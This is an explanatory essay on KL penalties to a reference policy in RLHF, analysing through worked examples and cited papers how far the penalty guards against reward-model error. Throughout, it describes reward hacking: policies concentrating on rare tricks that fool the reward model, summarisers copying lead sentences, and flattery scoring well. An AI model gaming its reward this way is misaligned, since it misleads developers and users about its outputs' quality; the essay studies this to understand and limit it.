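# KL penalties to a reference policy as protection against reward-model error

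## RLHF, the KL penalty and the question it raises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to produce text that people prefer. Developers ask people to compare a model's outputs, fit a second network (the reward model) to those comparisons, and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the score only estimates what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. They measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since revised) describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain the optimisation, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

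The penalty often helps. Researchers disagree about why it helps, and about which errors in the reward it can guard against.

### From comparisons to a proxy reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual training procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers start with a model that can already predict text and fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are good responses written by people. This produces the reference policy, π0. They keep one copy of it frozen and train another copy, the policy π, further.

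Labellers then look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal response. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers response y to y′ is σ(U(y) − U(y′)), where U(y) is the score of y and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores five points higher has a 99.3% chance. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, and training adjusts it to make the labellers' picks as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

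A reward model has plenty of room for error, because people often disagree in their judgements and those judgements can cover little of the text it scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of summaries of Reddit posts, found that its labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), collected 60,000 human judgements for its main summarisation models. During training, the reward model then scored two million responses from the policy, nearly all of which no human had judged.

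*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, as U = V + X. V is the true reward, the quality the designers care about, and X is the reward error, the difference between U and V. Training has access only to U.

The upper tail of X, the error on a response drawn from π0, matters a good deal. The errors are light-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, as it does for a normal distribution. They are heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. For example, an error above 20 occurs about twice in a billion draws under the exponential tail e^(−x), but once in 400 under the heavy tail 1/x².

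### The penalty and the policy it favours

In the last stage, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[U(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0), where KL(π ‖ π0) = E_π[log(π(y)/π0(y))].

Both averages are taken over responses from the trained policy π. With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. The coefficient β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. At the optimum, the last small increase in divergence adds proxy reward at a rate of β points per nat. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation, which adds the reward model's score at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over the tokens.

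KL divergence is asymmetric, and the penalty weights each response by how often π produces it. A response that π makes ten times likelier than π0 did contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats, each time it appears. Responses that π drops contribute almost nothing, because π never produces them. A policy could produce only responses that together had 1% of π0's probability and still have a divergence of just 4.6 nats. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, attributes training failures to this asymmetry, because a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviours without a high penalty if the reference distribution already contains them.

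The objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues state in their paper:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is thus an exponential tilt of the reference policy, meaning that it multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

The tilt is steep enough that a rare trick can dominate the policy. Suppose one in a thousand of π0's responses contains a trick that fools the reward model. Those responses score 5, all others score 0, and the trick adds nothing to true reward. At β = 1, the responses with the trick have a weight of 0.001 × e^5, about 0.148, against 0.999 for all others, so their share rises to about 13%. At β = 0.5, their weight is 0.001 × e^10, about 22, and their share rises to about 96%.

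| β | Exploit's share of responses | Average proxy reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 4.78 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 5.00 | 6.9 |

True reward does not improve in any row. Since exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), five points of error multiply a response's weight by the same factor as five points of quality. Only the exploit's rarity under π0 limits its share. If its initial probability had been one in a million, its share at β = 0.5 would be about 2%.

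The value of β means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs for this sort of reason. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, reports that human ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. On the scale of the example above, a β of 0.02 would put most of the trained policy's probability on the exploit unless π0 gave it a probability below e^(−250). One particular long response may well be that improbable, but a general habit such as flattery or copying is not.

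### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used it to train networks to generate melodies and candidate drug molecules. They first trained a network on data, then improved it by reinforcement learning with rewards such as hand-written rules of music theory. The data-trained network's melodies wandered, and hand-made rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". So they treated that network as a prior policy and penalised KL divergence from it to preserve what it had learned and the variety of its samples.

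One of their comparisons shows that the variety comes from the KL penalty's bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's own outputs. The simplest way to use the old network is to add log π0(y) to the reward, which favours text that is likely under π0. The best policy under that objective is deterministic and always produces the same top-scoring sequence. The KL penalty equals that log-probability term plus the entropy bonus, which favours diversity.

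Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It served as an entropy bonus and kept the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", r being their reward model. In their tasks on writing style, they asked labellers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues said the penalty was meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those in the reward model's training data.

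Only the point about the reward model's range concerns reward error. Fluency and diversity would be reasons to keep the penalty even if the reward model were perfect. Good results from penalised training are therefore weak evidence that the penalty protects against a wrong reward, because it may be helping in other ways.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in most of this early work, also limits how far each update can move the policy, but many small updates can still take it far from the fixed policy π0. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this limit, which keeps training stable, from the penalty towards π0, which is meant to counter reward hacking, where a policy gains proxy reward by exploiting errors in the proxy.

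### Penalty, cap and target

Developers can fix β and accept the resulting divergence, cap total KL and maximise reward under the cap, or choose a target KL and adjust β during training to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β for summarisation, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For their style tasks they adjusted β towards a target, because runs with the same β and different random seeds had ended at quite different divergences. Their controller compares the current KL with the target, clips the relative gap to at most 20% either way, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the clipped gap, so β changes by no more than 2% per step. They aimed for 6 nats in one task and 10 in the other.

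In theory, the penalty and the cap are interchangeable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), a paper on learning from preferences, proves that every solution of the penalised problem also solves a capped problem whose cap equals that solution's divergence, and that every capped solution corresponds to some penalty coefficient β. But the matching β depends on the reward function, and developers have to choose β or the cap before they know what exploits the reward model contains.

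In the toy example, raising the exploit's score from 5 to 50 with β fixed at 1 increases its share from 13% to practically all responses. With KL capped at 0.51 nats, its share stays at 13%, the most that cap allows for a one-in-a-thousand event. A controller targeting 0.51 nats would produce the same result by raising β to 10. If the score is instead 0.5, the fixed penalty keeps the exploit below 0.2%, but the cap still lets it reach 13% because it doesn't penalize movement below the limit. The fixed penalty is therefore the weaker protection when the error is large, and the cap is weaker when the error is small. A generous cap protects against neither large nor small errors, because making a one-in-a-thousand event certain takes only 6.9 nats, less than the 10-nat target above.

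### Caution about which errors?

An agent that was unsure of its reward would treat the score of 5 in the example with some caution and check how many comparisons supported it. If labellers had never judged a response containing the trick, the agent would lower the score and prefer responses whose value was better established. Acting on a low estimate where the estimate is uncertain is called pessimism, or conservatism. The KL penalty seems similar, since it also makes a policy slow to pursue high scores on unfamiliar responses, which raises the question of whether it is equivalent to pessimism.

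The KL penalty tracks how rare a response is under the reference policy π0, so it does not in general track how likely the reward model is to be wrong about that response. Two responses that are equally rare under π0 and equally common under the trained policy incur the same penalty, even if labellers have compared hundreds of examples like one and none like the other.

When labellers compare responses sampled from π0, as in the simplest version of Ziegler and colleagues' procedure, a response's rarity under π0 is a fair sign that the reward model has little data on it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical study, describes how a drifting policy moves into regions where the reward model is less reliable, and how optimisation amplifies the reward model's errors there. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends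 letting the policy move far enough to improve its behaviour, but not so far that the reward model stops being reliable. Rarity under π0 is a weaker sign when the comparisons include responses from other sources, as in Stiennon and colleagues' work, where labellers saw summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human authors and various baselines.

The KL penalty doesn't protect against reward-model error when the labels are wrong about ordinary outputs. Ziegler and colleagues found this with their summarisers. Before reinforcement learning, the model began its summary with the article's first three words for 10.4% of news articles. After training with the penalty, it did so for 77.6%. For Reddit posts, the 1.3% rate rose to 28.3%. Not all of this copying was error, since copied sentences tend to be true. The researchers judged 29 of 30 of the trained model's news summaries accurate,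 compared with 6 of 30 before training. Still, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers were checking for. Copying was never rare under the reference policy π0, so doing more of it added little to the KL penalty.

Researchers have answered the question in several ways. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the penalty as expressing a prior over outputs and the reward as evidence that updates it. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, come closest to answering yes. They prove that a penalised policy hedges against an imagined adversary who may alter the reward within limits. Kwa and colleagues answer that it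 depends on the tails of the error distribution. Good outcomes are guaranteed if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, but heavy-tailed errors carry no such guarantee. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, attribute the weakness to π0, which is usually only an imitation of people the designers trust.

Others propose changing the method. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model pessimistic and reports that the KL penalty then becomes unnecessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions of the objective, on the theory that the reward model is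 more accurate there. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also propose correcting the score. They call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy.

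## The KL penalty as a prior over outputs

Korbak and colleagues wrote their paper because they thought the reason for the KL penalty was "not widely understood". They argue that the penalty turns reward maximisation into Bayesian inference, where π0 is the prior and training approximates the posterior. This prior describes which texts are likely and does not represent uncertainty about the reward, so the Bayesian interpretation does not imply that the trained policy is suitably cautious about its reward.

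### Collapse without the penalty

Korbak and colleagues first consider training without a penalty, where the objective is just the average reward E_π[U(y)]. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it in any way among the texts that tie for first place. They call this distribution collapse. Its symptoms are less fluent and less varied text, which earlier researchers had seen in translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue.

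Korbak and colleagues treat collapse as a separate problem from errors in the reward. Even if U matched true reward on every text, the optimum would still be a single text, and they argue that nobody wants a language model that produces only one. One objection is that a user with a question often wants the single best answer, and that designers who value variety should reward it directly. They accept that there is a case for seeking a single best output in translation and summarisation, but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most likely output is often poor.

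Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a pass/fail reward, such as an automatic check on answers to maths problems. Every policy that produces only passing answers earns the maximum average reward, whether it repeats one answer or uses them all. A KL penalty breaks this tie. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is π0 restricted to passing answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

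In practice the penalty does not reliably prevent collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when β is low and all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate its probability. Two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under π0, so an answer that was much more likely under π0 stays dominant. Dymetman gives a second cause, which is that the filtered model may be too complicated for a real network to represent, while a single passing answer is easy to memorise. In a toy experiment with 27 possible sequences, nine of them passing, a model too simple to represent the filtered model put 97% of its probability on a single sequence at β = 0.1.

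### From penalised reward to a posterior

The optimal policy under the penalty is the exponential tilt, π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z. The Bayesian reading rests on comparing any other policy π with it:

KL(π ‖ π*) = E_π[log π(y) − log π*(y)]

= E_π[log π(y) − log π0(y) − U(y)/β + log Z]

= KL(π ‖ π0) − E_π[U(y)]/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[U(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

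The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, so maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from π*. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, which makes π* the unique optimum. If the network cannot represent π* exactly, the optimum is the policy it can represent with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand exploit at β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.65 and a KL penalty of 0.51. The difference, 0.14, equals log Z, where Z = 1.147. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity and its one condition, that Z is finite, which can fail when rewards are unbounded.

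To interpret π* as a posterior, Korbak and colleagues use control as inference, a framework that restates decision problems as problems in probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. The framework introduces a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means "optimal", and defines its probability for each text as

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(U(y)/β).

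Since a probability cannot exceed 1, U must never be positive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that one can shift any bounded reward to meet this condition without changing the optimal policy. With π0 as the prior, Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | O = 1) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / P(O = 1).

This is π*, with P(O = 1) as Z. Training a network to approximate a posterior by minimizing KL(π ‖ π*) is called variational inference.

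For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit is that designers can decide which distribution they want separately from how to sample from it. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use this separation to avoid training the language model. They run many attempts at a task in parallel with a fixed model. At chosen steps, they drop unpromising attempts and duplicate promising ones, using a small network that predicts future reward. On tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments, their method beat prompting and, with enough computation, ordinary reinforcement learning. But changing the method does not correct a faulty reward. The target π* depends only on π0, U and β, so a perfect sampler would produce the exploit as often as a perfectly trained network.

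### What the prior is about

The prior in this derivation is a probability distribution over texts. If π0(y) = 0.001, the reference policy produces y about once in a thousand samples, but that doesn't measure how confident anyone is that y is good. A prior about the reward would instead assign probabilities to hypotheses about what people want, and labellers' comparisons would update those probabilities. Ordinary RLHF uses the comparisons only to train the reward model, and the KL-penalised stage treats that model's scores as known. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given.

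The evidence, O, is also unusual because nobody observes it. The formula for its probability is stipulated to make the posterior match the optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the framework as "computation, not statistical inference". *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) defines an optimal action as one that the unknown best policy would take. It argues that using exponentiated reward as the probability that an action is optimal is a convenient approximation that can produce "invalid and arbitrarily poor posteriors".

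In one of Korbak and colleagues' examples, though, the likelihood has a clear meaning. Suppose U(y) is the log probability that a text y is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(U(y)) is that probability, and π* is the distribution we would get by sampling texts from π0 and keeping each one with that probability. Any other β raises the probability to the power 1/β, so a text would have to pass two such independent checks at β = 0.5 and fifty at β = 0.02.

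The same arithmetic applies to rewards learned from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(U(y) − U(y′)) is the odds that a labeller prefers y to y′. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of y relative to y′ by those odds. At β = 0.02, a value that worked well for InstructGPT, it multiplies that relative probability by the odds raised to the fiftieth power. If the scores are still on the Bradley–Terry scale, a one-point lead then multiplies it by about 5 × 10²¹. Fifty independent pieces of evidence might justify such an update, but a single reward model's estimate counted fifty times does not, because any error in it is also counted fifty times.

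The derivation does not determine β. Korbak and colleagues set it to 1 in their proof, remark that it "can be absorbed into r", their symbol for the reward, and concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. Dymetman calculates the β needed for 90% of outputs to pass a pass/fail check. It is 0.23 if 10% of the reference policy's outputs already pass, 0.45 if half do, and infinite if 90% do. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the pass rate and deriving β from it. The pass rate is easier to interpret, but the resulting β still does not depend on how reliable the check is. If β measured doubt about the reward, it should fall as labellers supplied more comparisons, but nothing in the derivation links β to the number of comparisons.

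### Adding doubt about the reward

The framework can accommodate an uncertain reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over the reward r that a text deserves. They keep the same likelihood and average it over that distribution:

P(O = 1 | y) = E[exp(r/β)].

The posterior is then proportional to π0(y) · E[exp(r/β)]. This is the policy that ordinary KL-penalised training would favour if each text's score were

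effective reward = β log E[exp(r/β)].

Because the exponential function curves upwards, high values of r raise the average of exp(r/β) more than equally distant low values reduce it. The effective reward therefore exceeds the mean reward μ whenever r is uncertain. If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(r/β)] = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β). The bonus for uncertainty, σ²/(2β), grows as σ increases or β decreases.

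Consider two responses that are equally likely under π0. Labellers have compared many responses like the first, and its reward is known to be 2. The second is unfamiliar, and the best estimate of its reward is 1, with a standard deviation of 2. A cautious agent and an agent that cared only about the mean would both choose the first. The table gives the unfamiliar response's share when these two are the only options.

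| β | Effective reward of the unfamiliar response | Its share using the mean reward | Its share after averaging the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12% | 99.8% |

At β = 1, the Bayesian calculation favours a response with a lower expected reward purely because its reward is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues note that the likelihood reading is only informal for a normal distribution, which has no upper bound, but the effect also occurs with bounded rewards. If the unfamiliar response's reward is either −1 or 3 with equal probability, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as the normal distribution, its effective reward at β = 1 is 2.33 and its share is 58%.

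The optimism comes from conditioning on O = 1. Learning that a text is optimal is evidence that its reward is high, and a less certain prior belief about that reward can move further. An agent that maximised expected reward minus the KL penalty would average r instead of exp(r/β), so its score would be μ, whatever the spread. Ordinary RLHF does the same if the reward model outputs the mean. So within the Bayesian reading, uncertainty either raises the score or has no effect on it. To get a score that falls with uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues have to add an adversary who picks the reward distribution, which changes the sign of the σ² term.

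### What the prior can exclude

A defender of the Bayesian reading can answer that the caution comes from π0. If the reference policy gives nearly all its probability to text that a person might have written, the reward model only has to be accurate on such text. Nonsense strings that the reward model wrongly scores highly would stay rare. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop an ambitious version of this idea. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world's text and propose conditioning it on desirable outputs by prompting or fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They consider this the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of language models, though they are unsure whether a model still behaves like a predictor after RLHF.

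The KL penalty's protection weakens as β falls. An exploit with probability p under π0 and a lead of s reward points over all other outputs makes up half of the optimal policy's outputs when s/β is about log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million exploit, that takes a lead of nearly 14 points at β = 1, but only 0.28 points at β = 0.02.

Human-like text can also mislead a judge. Hubinger and colleagues stress that developers can condition a predictor only on observations, not on the facts behind them. In their example, camera footage of a diamond in its vault is consistent with the diamond being there, but also with a thief having taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. A high reward-model score is likewise an observation, and it may come from a correct answer, flattery or a confident mistake. If these score equally well, the posterior keeps them in the proportions they had under π0. The safety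 of the result then depends on π0, which is itself a trained imitation and may assign the wrong probabilities to unusual text.

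## The KL penalty as a hedge against a wrong reward

Brekelmans and colleagues prove that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is the same as maximising reward under the worst error in a certain set. This is a form of pessimism, and it is the strongest reason to think that the penalty acts like uncertainty about the reward. The Bayesian reading gives no such reason, because it takes the reward as given. How much the penalty protects against reward errors depends on which errors are in the set.

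### A game against an imagined adversary

Suppose an agent chooses a policy π. An adversary who has seen π then subtracts an amount Δr(y) from the score of each response y, and the agent receives E_π[U(y) − Δr(y)]. An unrestricted adversary could make this as low as it liked, so the game imposes a limit for each prompt:

E_π0[exp(Δr(y)/β)] ≤ 1.

The adversary can raise a score by making Δr negative. If it lowers some scores, it must raise others to keep the average from exceeding 1. The limit is looser for rare responses. If a group of responses has total probability p under π0, the most the adversary can subtract from every score in the group is β log(1/p). At β = 1, that is 6.9 points for a group with probability one in a thousand and 13.8 points for one with probability one in a million.

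The adversary's best move follows from the identity behind the Bayesian reading. With Δr in place of U, and because KL divergence is never negative, that identity gives

E_π[Δr] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π0) + β log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)].

Under the limit, the last term is zero or negative, so the adversary can take away at most β · KL on average. It takes exactly that much by choosing

Δr(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)).

This choice is allowed because exp(Δr/β) then equals π/π0, which averages 1 under π0. The agent's worst-case reward is therefore E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0), which is the ordinary training objective. Brekelmans and colleagues derive this by convex duality, which rewrites a convex function such as KL divergence as the maximum of a family of linear functions. Here, each possible Δr gives one of the linear functions.

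The game is imaginary, but it yields a guarantee about real errors. If the reward error X satisfies the same limit, then the true reward V = U − X is one of the rewards that the adversary could have produced, and so

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

For every error in the set, a policy's true reward is at least as high as its penalised objective. This holds for any policy, including one that is only partly trained. It also holds however the errors relate to response quality, even if the reward model makes its largest mistakes on the worst responses.

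In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-thousand trick scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the adversary does the most damage at β = 1 by subtracting 4.86 points from responses with the trick and adding 0.14 to the others. Every response is then worth 0.14, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. At any optimum of the penalised objective, the worst-case error likewise accounts for all differences in score.

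In the example, the trick adds nothing to the true reward, so the real error is 5 on responses with the trick and 0 elsewhere. This error is 0.14 higher on every response than the adversary's choice, which raises the average of exp(X) under π0 to 1.147, slightly over the limit. As a result, the policy's true reward is 0 instead of the guaranteed 0.14. Subtracting log 1.147, which is about 0.14, corrects the guarantee.

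### How the result developed

The idea of an imaginary adversary came from work on decision-makers with limited resources. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) showed that a single choice under a KL penalty for moving away from a prior policy is equivalent to a game against an adversary. The adversary can lower the agent's rewards but incurs an exponential penalty for doing so. They also proved the indifference result and concluded that an agent can protect itself by spreading its probability over many options. They did not turn the adversary's penalty into a set of permitted errors, so they did not establish which wrong rewards a policy could withstand.

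*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extended the duality from single choices to sequences of decisions, and from KL to any convex penalty. In each case, the penalised policy is also optimal for some worst-case reward.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) gave an explicit set of rewards in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, which studied reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and no reference policy. They suggested that the result could be useful where a reward is learned or misspecified. They also proved a related result about changes to the environment, and illustrated it with a simulated robot that pushes a puck to a goal. Trained without the bonus, the robot always used the same route and almost always hit an obstacle that the researchers added after training. Trained with the bonus, it learned many routes and often got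 past the obstacle.

Brekelmans and colleagues point out that without a reference policy, though, the adversary's worst move raises some rewards and lowers none, and a stronger bonus can appear to make the policy less robust. Both problems disappear when the limit includes π0. In their grid-world experiment, an agent earned 5 points for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. Agents trained with a strong penalty could withstand large cuts to the reward for moving towards the pill. With a weak penalty, the agent behaved almost as if there were no adversary.

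*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction, starting with a set of rewards that the designer considers possible and deriving the penalty that protects against it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of sequential decisions.) If the set contains all rewards within a fixed distance of the estimate, the penalty is proportional to the length of the policy's vector of probabilities. Their method was also faster than a standard robust planning method, taking 0.03 seconds instead of 119 on a five-by-five grid where both the rewards and the environment's behaviour were uncertain. They can also recover the KL penalty, but only from a set that changes with the policy and caps the error on each action separately at β log(π/π0). The set in Brekelmans and colleagues' paper is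 larger, since it limits only an average.

### How much error a given divergence allows

The inequality behind the game also applies to errors outside the set. With the real error X in place of Δr, it reads

E_π[X] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π0) + β log E_π0[exp(X/β)].

This change-of-measure inequality uses the distribution of errors under π0 to bound the average error under π. It holds for every positive β, not only the coefficient used in training, so one can choose the value that gives the tightest bound.

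Suppose errors under π0 are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then E_π0[exp(X/β)] = exp(σ²/(2β²)), and the bound becomes β · KL + σ²/(2β). It is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), where

E_π[X] ≤ σ√(2 KL).

With σ = 1, a policy 10 nats from π0 can gain at most 4.5 points from error. This bound cannot be improved when the error is normally distributed, because a policy that tilts π0 towards high errors reaches it.

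Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound for any sub-Gaussian quantity, meaning one whose exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal distribution. Mroueh also analyses best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the reference policy, so 10 nats corresponds to the best of about 60,000 samples. The largest of 60,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.3, close to the 4.5 ceiling.

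The limit is higher for errors with fatter tails. For a class of distributions that includes the exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to KL. If errors under π0 follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, shifted to have mean 0, the limit at 10 nats rises from 4.5 to 14.5. For heavy-tailed errors, E_π0[exp(X/β)] is infinite at every β, so the inequality gives no limit.

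Mroueh applies these bounds mainly to the reward rather than to its errors. A small divergence limits improvement in true reward as well as exploitation, by the same formula. For example, if true reward is normally distributed under π0 with a standard deviation of 1, no training method can raise its average by more than 4.5 points while staying within 10 nats of π0.

The σ in the bound can also be much larger than the standard deviation of the error that developers would measure. In the example of the one-in-a-thousand trick, that standard deviation is only 0.16 under π0. A policy that always uses the trick is 6.9 nats from π0. With σ = 0.16, the formula would limit the average error to 0.6 points, but the actual average is 5. The smallest σ for which the sub-Gaussian bound holds here is about 1.3, which does give a limit of 5. Developers could easily miss the trick, because half of all samples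 of 700 responses from π0 would not contain it. If the trick were one in a million, nearly all samples of that size would not contain it.

### The belief that the penalty encodes

The adversary's limit, E_π0[exp(X/β)] ≤ 1, implies that the share of π0's responses with a reward error above x is at most exp(−x/β), because a larger share would by itself push the average over 1. So a designer who relies on the guarantee assumes that errors have finite exponential moments under π0, and that large errors become rarer at a rate set by β.

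This is a demanding assumption when β is small. The table shows the largest share of π0's responses that could have an error above one point. The last column shows how far the guaranteed minimum falls if errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| β | Permitted share with an error above 1 | Fall in the guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2.7 | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 1 in 7.4 | 1 point |
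| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 25 points |

With InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, errors above 0.1 points could affect at most 0.7% of responses. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an error of 0.1 turns an even choice between two responses into a preference of only 52.5% for one of them. A reward model trained on the judgements of labellers who often disagree is unlikely to be that accurate on 99.3% of outputs.

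At β = 0.02, a policy 10 nats from π0 has a penalty of 0.2 points, and the imagined adversary can lower its average score by at most that much. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 could account for as much as 4.5 points of the same policy's score. For the penalty to be that large, β would have to be at least 0.45. Eysenbach and Levine likewise found that an entropy bonus gives robustness only when its coefficient is relatively large.

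The policy can still turn out well when the reward model's errors fall outside the set. Suppose that quality and error are independent under π0 and both normal with mean 0, with variances τ² and σ². The optimal penalised policy then raises average quality by τ²/β and average error by σ²/β. Average quality therefore improves at every β, and it is at least as high as the penalised objective whenever τ² ≥ σ². The guarantee covers the worst relationship between quality and error, and real errors may be less harmful. But in such cases the good result depends on independence and normal tails, which are properties of the reward model and not effects of the penalty.

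### Does the adversary represent real uncertainty?

The duality does not establish that a penalised agent is sensibly cautious, because every convex penalty protects against some adversary, as Husain and colleagues showed. If π0 produced random strings of characters, the KL penalty would come with the same guarantee, but the designer would then need to know how large the reward model's errors were on random strings. The duality shows that the policy is hedging against some errors in the reward, but whether they match those of an actual reward model is an empirical question.

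There is little reason to expect a close match, since the adversary's set of options depends only on π0 and β and would not change if the reward model were more accurate. The reference policy π0 is also an unreliable proxy for the reward model's training data, which usually comes from an earlier policy or a mixture of policies, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* notes.

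*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a set of possible rewards built from the reward model itself. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, puts a confidence region around the weights fitted to the comparisons, and optimises the policy against the worst weights in that region. This region can shrink as data accumulate, and it can be wide for some features and narrow for others. Developers using a KL penalty could imitate the shrinking by lowering β as their reward model improved, but they would have to judge how much to lower it. A single coefficient also could not account for their having more doubt about the reward for legal advice than for spelling.

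Worst-case protection also differs from having a probability distribution over rewards, because it specifies which errors are allowed but not how likely each one is. An agent with such a distribution could weigh reward functions by probability, but that would not by itself make it cautious, because a policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward function, as Wang and colleagues prove. An agent that cares only about expected reward has no use for a KL penalty. Pessimism also requires giving bad possibilities extra weight, which the KL-penalised objective does without estimating how uncertain the reward is.

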